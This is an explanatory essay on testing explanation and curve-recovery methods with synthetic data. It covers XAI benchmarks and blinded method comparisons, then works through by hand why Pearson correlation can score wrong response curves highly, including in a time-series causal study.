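XAI-Bench, a 2021 software library from Liu and colleagues, lets researchers vary design choices that a single benchmark would fix. Researchers can set any correlation between the inputs, and the outcome can be linear, a set of steps, a sum of curves, or a weighted sum whose weights reverse when the inputs add up to a negative number. The library rescales every outcome to a variance of 1, so a model that always predicts the average has a mean squared error of 1 on every dataset.

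Liu and colleagues compared seven explanation methods against random weights, using five scores. The results depended heavily on the score. In one test, a neural network learned a sum of curves from inputs with a correlation of 0.5. Estimates from SHAPR, a Shapley method designed for dependent inputs, had a correlation of 0.930 with the true Shapley values, compared with 0.810 for ordinary SHAP and −0.127 for breakDown, which came last. On a different score, monotonicity, breakDown came first with 0.562, but this was only slightly higher than the 0.525 for random weights.

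They also raised the correlation between inputs from 0 to 0.99. On the linear data with independent inputs, most methods scored above 0.9 for faithfulness, the correlation between a method's weights and the change in prediction when each input is removed. Scores generally fell as the inputs became more dependent, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, lost up to about 90% of its score. Some of this drop may reflect a change in the right answer, because the score fills in a removed input conditional on the remaining ones. If those almost determine the missing value, removing it changes the prediction very little.

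In their 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues vary the kind of data instead. They start with computer-generated birds that have separate parts, such as a beak and wings, and measure a part's importance by removing it. For the image test, they turn the birds into silhouettes. For the time-series test, they trace each outline and record the distance from the centre to each point along it, which gives a series of up to 1,251 steps. The tabular test uses a formula with three inputs, each divided into 100 steps, and defines importance as the change in the model's output when an input goes down by one step.

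The table gives the average overlap between estimated and true importance, where 1 is perfect. If the true shares of importance were 0.7 and 0.3 and a method estimated 0.5 and 0.5, the overlap would be 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

| Method | Images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | not tested | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
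| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.784 |
| T-SHAP, two versions | not tested | 0.386 and 0.424 | not tested |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method was consistently faithful across the three kinds of data. But only LIME and KernelSHAP were tested on all three, and the image scores varied so much between cases that their differences are hard to interpret. On images, LIME had the lowest overlap but the best result on a second score, 0.932 where chance is 0.5. LIME first divides an image into segments, which separates the bird from the background. That was enough to do well on the second score, even though LIME often picked the wrong part of the bird.

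The gradient method scored 0.980 on tables because the answer key was nearly the same quantity that the method computes. The key was the change in output over one small step, which is almost exactly the gradient times the size of the step. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were at a disadvantage because they compare each input with zero, a much larger change. On the ocean maps, where the answer key was the contribution measured from zero, the gradient method scored close to zero.

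There is no standard way to settle such differences. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed sixteen image benchmarks with built-in answers and found no consensus on how best to evaluate explanations. Most had been proposed without an analysis of earlier benchmarks.

### Hiding the function from those who estimate it

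A researcher who knows the true curve can tune a method towards it without meaning to, for instance by choosing a degree of smoothing that suits it. In *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling*, Thiébaut, Perperouglou and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by dividing the work among four teams. One team generated the data and scored the results, while the other three applied their own statistical methods without knowing the true curves.

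The task was to recover the curve relating an exposure, such as air pollution, to the risk of an outcome when the recorded exposure contains random error, which flattens the estimated curve. Suppose the true exposure x has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5, the ratio used in the study's first stage. If both are normally distributed, an ordinary regression estimates a true slope of 1 as 1/1.5 = 0.67. For a parabola x², it estimates the coefficient as 0.67² = 0.44, so the error reduces the curvature more than the slope.

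The first team took its five functions from published health research. One was J-shaped, like the relation between body mass index and mortality, and one was a straight line. Two stayed flat up to a threshold and then rose, and the last levelled off at high doses. Each dataset had 15,000 people, and 250 of them had a second measurement so that the teams could estimate the size of the measurement error. The teams returned estimates at 200 exposure values. The mean squared error included only the estimates at values between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the true exposure, and the teams did not know these limits.

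For comparison, the first team also fitted curves to the true exposure, which showed the best result one could reasonably expect, and to the recorded exposure with no correction. The organisers had predicted that Bayesian methods and multiple imputation would do best and that SIMEX would come last. SIMEX adds increasing amounts of artificial error, tracks how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to zero error. SIMEX came first and multiple imputation second, while the Bayesian methods and regression calibration did worse on average than no correction.

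This result went against the organisers' expectations, so it is hard to attribute to favouritism. But Thiébaut and colleagues acknowledge that five datasets are too few to rank the methods. They later generated 150 more, with different sample sizes and amounts of error, and then ten new versions of each. Blinding was also hard to maintain. After seeing the unblinded results, some team members objected to the settings for one type of curve, and the project added another type that those members thought would work better. Thiébaut and colleagues accept that if this late addition did well, the result would be weaker evidence.

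### When the generator suits the method

Blinding prevents people from tuning a method to the answer, but the generator may still share the method's assumptions, which is the main objection to synthetic tests. The ocean maps are a mild example, because they use an additive function with a baseline of zero, for which Occlusion and Integrated Gradients are guaranteed to be correct.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) has a stronger form of the problem. Kendiukhov tested whether the attention weights of two neural networks trained on gene activity in single cells reveal which genes regulate which. These weights determine how much a network draws on one gene when processing another. Kendiukhov theorized that pooling cells in different states dilutes the signal, so larger samples should give worse results. On synthetic data, the recovery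 score did fall, from 0.847 with 200 cells to 0.623 with 2,000. But Kendiukhov writes in a supplementary note that the generator "encodes our theoretical assumptions by design", so the experiment confirms only that the theory is consistent with itself.

In real data, going from 200 to 1,000 kidney cells reduced the score for the top-ranked gene pairs in all nine runs, but a score based on the full ranking of pairs rose from 0.86 to 0.93. The synthetic experiment had not indicated that the conclusion would depend on which score was used.

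A similar problem arises in research on dose-response curves, which show how an outcome changes with the amount of a treatment. Bockel-Rickermann, Vanderschueren and colleagues (2023), in *Using representation balancing to learn conditional-average dose responses from clustered data*, point out that one leading method assumes a gradual change in the kind of people who receive each dose. The common benchmarks satisfy that assumption, but real data may not. For example, an insurer may put similar customers into the same price tier, which produces separate clusters. The researchers therefore built a benchmark with clusters, but they also proposed a new method designed for clustered data. A good result for that method on their own benchmark could likewise reflect data that fit the method's assumptions, although they tested it on the older benchmarks too.

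*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) cites 2021 work by Curth and colleagues showing that even minor changes to a data generator can dramatically alter which methods rank highest. According to Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues, the same work found that researchers seldom examine what makes their synthetic datasets difficult.

CausalProfiler deals with this by generating many datasets at random. The user specifies a range of causal models by setting the number of variables, how densely they are connected, the type of function and the noise, and also specifies the questions a method has to answer. The software then samples models from that range and computes the true answers. It can also break a method's assumptions, for example by hiding a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If a method does well across the whole range, its success is less likely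 to depend on one convenient formula. The user still chooses the range, though, and Panayiotou and colleagues note that the software may sample some models far less often than others.

### What failure on an easy case shows

Defenders of synthetic tests can reply that a simple formula can expose a bad method even if it doesn't resemble the real world. A method recommended for complex networks in general ought to work on a network that has learned a simple sum. If it fails there, the general claim is false, though success wouldn't show that the method can handle interactions or scarce data.

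The LRP variant that lost the sign of contributions is a good example. The error found in the benchmark followed from the method's equations, so it was likely to appear elsewhere. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) reports the same problem in a second benchmark, which used an image network trained to judge whether circular or square frames covered more of a picture. The pixels of one shape count for a given answer and those of the other count against it, so the correct signs are known, but some of the methods failed to distinguish them.

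Some low scores have other causes. The gradient did badly on the ocean maps because it estimates a different quantity. KernelSHAP's overlap of 0.007 on time series may be largely due to its settings, since it treated every time step as a separate input and used a small reference dataset to save computing time.

An easy case is also useful when a method passes it. Kendiukhov found that attention weights did not improve predictions of what happens when a gene is switched off, beyond what simple statistics for each gene already provided. The study had no decisive positive control, meaning a realistic case with a known regulatory signal that the procedure could be shown to detect. Kendiukhov therefore concedes that the negative result could in principle be due to the test rather than the networks, though several internal checks make this less likely. Planting a known signal in the data is one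 way to provide such a control.

### Real inputs with invented outcomes

Semi-synthetic data are a compromise in which the researcher keeps the inputs of a real dataset and generates only the outcomes from a formula, as Chen and colleagues did with their 1,000 gene measurements. The data then have realistic gaps, skewed distributions and dependence between inputs, and the researcher still knows the true function.

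Some benchmarks imitate real inputs instead of reusing them. Liu and colleagues did this with a wine dataset that has eleven chemical measurements and a quality rating. They drew new inputs from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the real ones, then rated each artificial wine according to the most similar real wines. The artificial inputs differed from the real ones by 0.20 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Liu and colleagues could compute exact Shapley values for the artificial inputs, but not for the real ones, whose joint distribution is unknown.

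Semi-synthetic tests are most convincing about problems that come from the inputs. If a method fails because two real measurements are almost identical, or because few patients received a high dose, it will probably fail on the real outcome too. The tests are much less informative about the shape of the true function, its interactions and its noise, because the researcher has to invent these. Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues complain that the invented parts of dose-response benchmarks often come with no justification, even though the real inputs make the data look realistic. Taking the functions from published studies, as Thiébaut and colleagues did, helps with this problem.

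The quality of the model may also change between the test and the application. After the test with circles and squares, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff applied the same methods to a network that counts atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, in climate simulations. The first network had 450,000 training images and was right more than 99% of the time, while the second had 2,370 and was right 62% of the time. On the climate task, they could check whether the methods again disagreed about signs, but not which methods were correct, because the correct explanations were unknown. A method that was accurate on the first network would also be applied here to a much less accurate model.

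The gap between synthetic and real data is even larger for AllotNet, Nowak's model of how people choose who should receive scarce humanitarian aid. Nowak specified the preferences of an artificial population, generated 104 million responses from it, and trained the model without the true values. The model passed all sixteen checks set in advance, and one of its components reached 99% of the noise ceiling. Nowak has not yet trained it on any real responses, and the planned study of real people will provide only several thousand comparisons for each group in the sample. Nowak has registered a hierarchical Bayesian model, the established choice for small samples, as the baseline for data on that scale.

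## What correlation measures and what it ignores

Pearson correlation, r, is a common recovery score for curves. It lies between −1 and 1 whatever the units, which makes it easy to report and compare. But it ignores the size of an effect, and it can be high even when the estimated curve has the wrong shape.

### A correlation worked by hand

Call the true curve g and the estimate h. The researcher chooses a grid of input values, reads off both curves at each grid point, and centres them. The correlation is then

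r = (average product of the two centred curves) / (s_g × s_h)

where s_g and s_h are the standard deviations of the two curves over the grid.

Suppose a method returns the V-shaped function h = |x| instead of the parabola x² from the running example.

| Value of x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True curve g | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Estimate h | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
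| g, centred | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h, centred | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Product | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The average squares of the centred curves are 0.175 and 0.14, so r = 0.15/√(0.175 × 0.14) = 0.958. The score is high even though the V has a sharp corner where the true curve, the parabola, is smooth. The curves also differ in the effect of a small increase in x. On the parabola, the effect is almost nothing near zero and grows steadily as x increases, while on the right-hand side of the V it is constant.

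Published tests use thresholds in this range. Asanuma (2026), in *EML-CD*, tested a method that writes each causal relation as a formula, and describes ten of eleven types of function as faithfully recovered, with correlations of at least 0.96. The parabola and the V are both among the ten. For inputs spread evenly on both sides of zero, as in that test, a perfect parabola and a perfect V have a correlation of 0.968, so a method that confused the two would still have passed. (The paper also plots each recovered curve against the true one, which is a better check.)

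### Shifting and stretching the estimate

Replacing h with a + b·h leaves r unchanged if b is positive and reverses its sign if b is negative. The constant a shifts every value and the average equally, so it disappears when the researcher centres the curve. The factor b multiplies each centred value, so the numerator of the formula is multiplied by b and the standard deviation in the denominator by |b|. These factors cancel except for the sign of b. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result and notes that it holds for any regression model.

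An estimate at one tenth of the true effect, 0.1x², therefore scores r = 1, and so does 100x² + 7.

The square of r shows what this amounts to. Suppose the researcher may shift and stretch h freely to bring it as close to g as possible. Once both curves are centred, the average squared gap after a stretch of b is

s_g² − 2b·r·s_g·s_h + b²·s_h²

This is smallest when b = r·s_g/s_h, where it equals s_g²(1 − r²). The variance of g is s_g², so r² is the share of the variation in g that h explains after its best shift and stretch. For the V, the best stretch is 1.07 and the remaining gap is 0.0143, so r² = 1 − 0.0143/0.175 = 0.918 and r = 0.958.

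If r = 1, the estimate can be shifted and stretched to match the true curve exactly, but finding the right shift and stretch requires the true curve. Reporting r² instead of r also hides a flipped sign. If the true curve is a parabola and the estimate is the same parabola upside down, r = −1 but r² = 1.

### What mean squared error adds

MSE splits into three parts:

MSE = (mean of h − mean of g)² + (s_h − s_g)² + 2·s_h·s_g·(1 − r)

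This follows from writing each gap as the difference between the means plus the difference between the centred curves. When the gap is squared, the cross terms average to zero, and the centred part averages s_h² + s_g² − 2·r·s_h·s_g, which rearranges into the last two terms. The first term measures offset and the second measures the error in spread. The correlation appears only in the last factor, 1 − r.

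The next table applies the formula to five estimates of x² on the same five points. All the curves are centred, so the first term is zero.

| Estimate | Spread term | Last term | MSE | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.958 |
| 0.1x² | 0.142 | 0 | 0.142 | 1 |
| 3x² | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 1 |
| −x² | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | −1 |
| Flat line | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 | undefined |

The curve at a tenth of the true size has a higher correlation than the V, but its MSE is more than nine times as large. MSE alone is not enough either, because it gives the same score to a curve three times too large and a curve that is upside down. *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) makes this point about models of river flow, where many combinations of the three terms lead to the same total. It also shows that MSE favours estimates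 that are too flat, because when the shape is imperfect, the spread that gives the lowest MSE is r·s_g, which is less than the true spread.

*Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, gives an example of ten daily temperature forecasts whose correlation with the observed temperatures is 0.914, yet on the first day the forecast was 5°C and the temperature was −1°C. The MSE is 10 square degrees, which the formula splits into 0.64 for offset, 2.65 for spread and 6.71 for the last term. Offset and spread, which have no effect on r, therefore make up about a third of the error. If every forecast had been 20 degrees higher, the correlation would still be 0.914.

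The correlation between predictions and outcomes can also level off during training while the MSE is still falling. Yan and colleagues found this when they trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They explain that training can keep correcting the mean and spread of the predictions with little improvement in the correlation.

### The case for correlation

One good reason to use a score that ignores scale is that many models normalise their inputs and outputs. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series*, estimate curves for how one variable affects the later values of another. They standardise every variable before training, so the curves are in standard deviations instead of the original units. They chose Pearson correlation because it measures shape "independently of scale differences introduced by model normalization".

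Another reason to use correlation is that the two things being compared may have no common scale. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) studies short verbal explanations of single units in a neural network, such as "pets" for a unit that is active on pictures of dogs and cats. To score an explanation, a researcher compares the unit's activation on each input with the probability that the concept is present. The activation's scale is arbitrary, so the squared difference between activation and probability would mean little.

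Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by corrupting correct concept labels. In one check they deleted half of the labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and in the other they added incorrect labels. A usable score should drop in both checks. Pearson correlation was one of five scores that passed both.

The researcher may also want to know only the shape. Yan and colleagues cite gene activity across a tissue sample, where the relative trend is more informative than the exact amounts. *Predictive modeling for limited distributed targets* (2023) uses correlation as its main measure because errors in scale and location need a separate analysis, and MSE mixes them with everything else.

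Finally, a correlation always lies between -1 and 1, so one failed run can lower an average correlation only by a limited amount. Mean squared error (MSE) has no upper limit, and one failed run can make its average almost meaningless. In another of Asanuma's tests, a comparison method had an average MSE of 7,644, against 3.67 for the new method. Nearly all of the 7,644 came from one of three random seeds, on which the fitted function was badly wrong outside its training data.

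### How far the case holds

The argument from normalisation is weaker than it looks, because the researcher who normalised the data knows the means and standard deviations used and can reverse the step. Suppose the true slope is 2, the input has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the outcome has one of 4. In standardised units the slope is 2 × 0.5/4 = 0.25, and multiplying by 4/0.5 restores it to 2. If the method had returned 0.1, the same conversion would give 0.8, which is 60% too small. The correlation is 1 in both cases. Kuskova and colleagues computed their means and standard deviations from the simulated series, so they could have converted their curves the same way.

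Differences in units are a reason to use correlation for neuron activations, but not for most response curves. ICE, partial dependence and ALE all return curves in the units of the model's prediction, so a researcher can compare their heights directly with each other and with the true curve. When two methods return different units, as the gradient and the contribution do in the ocean-map benchmark, they often estimate different quantities, and scoring both by correlation does not make them comparable.

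Some uses require only the shape of an effect, but decisions often depend on its size. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by up to 12 points, and a method recovers the shape of the dose-response curve exactly but puts the maximum reduction at 1.2 points. A doctor who believed the estimate would probably not prescribe the drug. The same problem affects predictions of how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers alter one of its genes. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* points out that the field's usual correlation score does not penalise predictions that are consistently too small or too large, so it also reports a distance between predicted and observed values.

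### Flat true curves

An input with no effect has a flat true curve, whose centred values and standard deviation are all zero, so the formula for r becomes 0/0. Correlation therefore cannot score a method on a decoy, such as x₃ in the running example. An estimate of 0.01x₃ is nearly right and an estimate of 5x₃ is a serious false alarm, but r is undefined for both. The MSE of a centred estimate in this case is s_h², which is 0.00003 for the first and 8.3 for the second if x₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 1.

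Software usually returns a missing value here. If the researcher leaves missing values out of the average, a method that reports false effects for every decoy can have the same average score as one that reports none. Kuskova and colleagues simulate a system that includes a variable with no effect on the outcome, but their recovery scores cover only the variable that has an effect.

A flat estimate of a curve that is not flat causes the same failure. A method that misses an effect completely then gets no score instead of a bad one. (Yan and colleagues state their rule for any stretch b of zero or more, but the proof in their appendix excludes zero, as it has to.)

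Nearly flat curves are more misleading, because r is defined but means little. If the true curve is 0.001x and the estimate is 5x, r is 1. An answer key computed from a finite sample has a little random error, and when the curve is nearly flat, r depends mostly on that error.

### The grid as a set of weights

Every average in the formula for r runs over the grid points, so a region with more points counts for more. The range matters as well. Let the true curve be x² and the estimate the straight line x, and compute r on a fine grid:

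| Grid | r |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| From −1 to 1, with nine tenths of the points above zero | 0.54 |
| Evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | 0.97 |

The curves are the same in every row. On the full range, the line shows the correct direction of the effect on one side and the wrong direction on the other, so the two halves cancel. As the grid moves to the positive side, the mistake on the negative side counts less.

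MSE and correlation both depend on the grid, but the grid also determines the averages and standard deviations in the correlation formula. A few extreme points can raise both standard deviations so much that errors elsewhere have little effect on the correlation. *Forecast verification* lists sensitivity to outliers among the properties of r. It also warns that results pooled from many samples are weighted towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather.

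The choice of grid determines how much each part of the input counts toward the score. An evenly spaced grid gives equal weight to equal stretches of the input, while a grid based on percentiles, like that of Heiß and colleagues, gives equal weight to equal shares of the data. Kuskova and colleagues use 81 points between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the input. Leaving out the ends is reasonable because estimates there rest on few observations, but the score then doesn't cover extreme values, which may matter most to a user.

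Oikarinen and colleagues found that the choice of inputs can change whether the score passes a check. To save effort, some researchers evaluate an explanation only on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, plus a random selection of others. With inputs chosen this way, Pearson correlation failed one of the two checks it had otherwise passed.

### When one trend dominates

Suppose the true curve is 5x + cos(2πx) for x between −1 and 1, a rising line with waves large enough that the curve falls around x = −0.75 and x = 0.25. An estimate of 5x misses the waves, so it gets the direction of the effect wrong in both places. Its correlation with the true curve is still 0.971, because the line accounts for 94% of the curve's variance. An estimate with the waves upside down, 5x − cos(2πx), has a correlation of 0.887. If the researcher subtracts 5x from both curves first, that correlation becomes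 −1.

Almost any weather forecast that is warm in summer and cold in winter will correlate well with the actual temperature. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) therefore warns that direct correlations can be misleadingly high. It follows the standard practice of subtracting the climate average from both the forecast and the observation before correlating them. It says that a correlation of 0.5 between these differences corresponds to a forecast with the same error as simply predicting the climate average.

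The 0.5 comes from the MSE formula. If the forecast and the observations have the same mean and the same standard deviation s, the MSE is 2s²(1 − r). Always predicting the average has an MSE of s², and the two are equal when r = 0.5. Likewise, an estimated response curve with the right overall spread and a correlation of 0.4 has a larger squared error than a flat line at the mean.

Subtracting a baseline helps only if the baseline contains the dominant pattern. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that predict how gene activity changes when researchers alter a gene that was not in the training data. The usual score subtracts the activity of unaltered cells, but altered cells often change in similar ways whichever gene is altered. In one dataset, 46% of altered cells were in an early phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of unaltered cells. Viñas Torné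 and colleagues therefore added a baseline that ignores which gene was altered and always predicts the average altered cell. This baseline beat the three models on correlation across all genes in each of ten datasets. Results for root mean squared error were similar, so switching to a score that accounts for size would not have solved this problem.

The researcher can fit a straight line to each response curve and compare the residuals. This doesn't work if the estimated curve is a straight line, because its residuals are all zero and r is undefined.

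### Spearman's rank correlation

Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank and then applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. It is less sensitive to outliers than Pearson correlation, since the largest value has the same rank however large it is. But any strictly increasing distortion of the estimate, even a curved one, leaves the score unchanged, whereas Pearson correlation is unchanged only if the distortion is a straight line.

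Compare a gentle slope, 0.5 + 0.1x, with a sharp S-shaped rise, 1/(1 + e^(−4x)):

| Value of x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle slope | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| S-shaped rise | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Rank on either curve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The ranks are identical, so Spearman's correlation is exactly 1. Pearson correlation is only slightly lower, at 0.954. But if x is a dose, the first curve means that every extra unit helps equally, while the second means that almost all the benefit comes between −1 and 1, and going from 1 to 2 adds very little. Spearman's correlation is also 1 for the V and the parabola.

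Spearman's correlation can also penalize small errors too heavily where a curve levels off. Suppose the S-shaped rise is the true curve, and an estimate matches it except for the last two values, which are 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.982 and 1.000. Errors of at most 0.02 swap the top two ranks and lower the score to 0.9. The gentle slope, which is wrong by 0.3 or more at four of the five points, still has a perfect score.

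## A worked case: causal response curves in time series

Researchers who study cause and effect in time series often train one flexible model on many variables, then report a single number, called an edge score, for each pair. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kuskova and colleagues argue that the model has learned a whole curve for each pair and that a single number doesn't show the curve's shape. They propose a way to read the curves off the model and test it on synthetic data, using Pearson correlation as the recovery score. Their formulas are simple enough that we can work out by hand what a wrong curve would have scored on the same test.

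### One number for each relationship

Kuskova and colleagues use "causal" throughout in the sense introduced by the economist Clive Granger, in which one series causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the rest of the available data can do. A falling barometer meets this definition for storms, although pushing the needle down would not produce one. In *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) explain that different processes can produce the same data, so without further assumptions, predictive evidence cannot show what an intervention would do. Kuskova and colleagues say that their curves describe the model's behaviour. In their synthetic data one variable does drive another, so the difference between predicting a variable and driving it matters mainly for their real data.

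The model is Neural Additive Vector Autoregression (NAVAR), which comes from Bussmann, Nys and Latré (2020), in *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series*. With three series X, Y and Z, it predicts the next value of Y as

β + f_X(last K values of X) + f_Y(last K values of Y) + f_Z(last K values of Z)

Each f is a small neural network that takes the past values (lags) of one variable and outputs that variable's contribution at a given time. The model is additive across variables, but each network can combine its lags in any way. Kuskova and colleagues list eight lags and one hidden layer of 32 units as their standard settings. They rescale every series to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before training.

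Training minimises the squared prediction error plus λ times the absolute size of the contributions. This penalty pushes unnecessary contributions towards zero. The edge score from X to Y is the standard deviation of X's contribution over time. If X has no effect, its contribution is constant and the score is zero.

Contributions with different shapes can get the same edge score. Suppose X is spread evenly between −1 and 1. A contribution of x then has a standard deviation of 0.577. So do −x, which has the opposite effect, and a step that equals −0.577 for negative x and +0.577 for positive x, so all three get the same score.

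Kuskova and colleagues also point out that the score does not cleanly measure a curve's strength. The squared score is the sum of two parts. The first is the variance of the average contribution across values of X's latest lag, and the second is the variation that remains among times when that lag is the same. Older lags can produce the second part, so a weak curve may have a high score.

### Reading a curve off the model

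To recover the curve, the researchers use a version of ICE that they call lag-aggregated. They choose a value x, replace all K lags of X with it, leave the other series as they were, and record how much the prediction changes. They repeat this at every time step and average:

ĝ(x) = average over t of [prediction with every lag of X set to x − ordinary prediction]

Because the model is additive, β and the contributions of Y and Z cancel in the subtraction. This leaves f_X(x, x, …, x) minus the average contribution of X. Apart from a constant shift, the curve is therefore the network's response to a history in which X has always been x.

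Bussmann and colleagues had also compared learned contributions with known functions, including a cosine and a V shape, but only by eye, whereas Kuskova and colleagues quantified the match.

### Three series and four mechanisms

The synthetic system has a source X, a target Y and a decoy Z:

X_t = 0.6 X_{t−1} + noise + jump

Y_t = 0.3 Y_{t−1} + g(X_{t−1}) + noise

Z_t = 0.6 Z_{t−1} + noise

The jump is +1.5 or −1.5, each with probability 7.5%, and otherwise zero. Without jumps, X would stay close to zero and the model would have little data on the curve's outer parts. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of X without jumps is 0.3/√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.375. X would then go beyond ±0.6, where two of the four functions change, only about 11% of the time and almost never reach ±1.2. With jumps, its standard deviation is about 0.82.

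The function g takes one of four forms. For each form, the researchers ran the whole procedure 15 times and scored the estimated curve against g at 81 points, from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of X.

| Mechanism | g(x) | Edge score: mean (range) | Recovery r: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x, held level beyond ±1.2 | 0.626 (0.601–0.664) | 0.996 (0.991–0.999) |
| Saturating | x, held level beyond ±1 | 0.650 (0.630–0.675) | 0.996 (0.991–0.999) |
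| Sign-changing | −x between −0.6 and 0.6, x elsewhere | 0.634 (0.610–0.670) | 0.977 (0.975–0.980) |
| Threshold | 0 between −0.6 and 0.6, −1.6 below and +1.6 above | 0.632 (0.605–0.668) | 0.968 (0.961–0.973) |

The edge scores overlap too much to show which function produced the data. This is partly because Kuskova and colleagues chose formulas with similar overall strength. But their argument only requires that very different curves can share a score, and the table shows that they can. Other single-number summaries, such as the average or the largest absolute contribution, distinguished the functions no better.

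The researchers chose correlation because of the normalisation, and it measures what they call "directional fidelity". They conclude from the results that the method reliably recovers the form of the true function, including thresholds and sign changes. But r summarises a whole curve in a single number, so it is open to the same objection as the edge score. Whether 0.968 or 0.977 is high depends on what a curve without the threshold or the sign change would have scored.

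### What wrong curves would score

The values of x lie on a fine, even grid from −L to L, with L = 2 at first. All four functions are antisymmetric, meaning that g(−x) = −g(x), and so is a straight line through zero. Their averages over the grid are therefore zero, so no centring is necessary and averages over the positive half are enough. Measuring x in units of L, as u = x/L, simplifies the calculation further, because u runs from 0 to 1 on the positive half and the cut-off of 0.6 becomes u = 0.6/L = 0.3.

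Start with a straight line against the sign-changing function. The average of x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3. That is the average square of both curves, because reversing a sign does not change a square. Their product is −x² below u and +x² above it. The part below u would have added u³/3 to the average and instead subtracts it, so the average product is (1 − 2u³)/3. Dividing by 1/3 gives

r = 1 − 2u³ = 1 − 0.054 = 0.946

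The line rises everywhere, while the true curve falls through the middle 30% of the grid. The score stays high because x is near zero there, and such points have little effect on it.

A better imitation is zero in the middle and equal to x outside it, so it never reverses. Its product with the true curve is x² above u and zero below, which averages (1 − u³)/3, and its own average square is the same. Then

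r = √(1 − u³) = √0.973 = 0.986

This is higher than the 0.977 in the study, and it is the highest value possible for a curve that never falls. The true curve drops from 0.6 to −0.6 in the middle section, and the closest curve that never falls replaces that section with its average, zero.

For the threshold function the height of the step makes no difference to r, so set it to 1. Its average square is 1 − u, the share of the grid beyond the cut-off. The average product with a straight line is the part of x above u, (1 − u²)/2. Hence

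r = (1 − u²)/2 ÷ √((1 − u)/3) = (√3/2)(1 + u)√(1 − u) = 0.942

The saturating curve correlates more strongly with the threshold function than the line does. On the rescaled grid, it rises to 0.5 and then stays level. The interval from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.08 to the average product, and the interval above 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average squares are 1/6 for the curve and 0.7 for the threshold function, so r = 0.33/√(0.7/6) = 0.966. The curve has no flat region around zero and no jump, but its score is within 0.002 of the 0.968 reported for the threshold mechanism.

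The study's "linear" function is not quite a straight line, because it is level beyond ±1.2, which is 40% of this grid. For a function that levels off at a fraction v of the way to L, the same steps give a straight line a score of

r = (3 − v²)/(2√(3 − 2v))

This is 0.984 for the linear mechanism (v = 0.6) and 0.972 for the saturating one (v = 0.5). The two functions correlate with each other at 0.997, so a method that swapped the two, returning the saturating curve for linear data and the linear curve for saturating data, would score slightly above the reported 0.996 on both.

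These results depend on the width of the grid:

| Wrong curve | True function | L = 1.5 | L = 2 | L = 2.5 | Reported r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Linear | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.996 |
| Straight line | Saturating | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.957 | 0.996 |
| Saturating curve | Linear | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Straight line | Sign-changing | 0.872 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.977 |
| Flat middle, no reversal | Sign-changing | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.977 |
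| Straight line | Threshold | 0.939 | 0.942 | 0.936 | 0.968 |
| Saturating curve | Threshold | 0.947 | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.968 |

A wider grid includes more of the region where the sign-changing function equals x, so wrong curves that get the outer part right score higher. For the two clipped functions, it includes more of the flat part, so the straight line scores lower.

The formulas are exact only for a very fine grid. With 81 points from −2 to 2, the straight line's score against the sign-changing function is 0.954 instead of 0.946, because the points at ±0.6 fall on the outer side of the cut-off. The other scores for L = 2 change by 0.002 or less.

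### What the recovery scores establish

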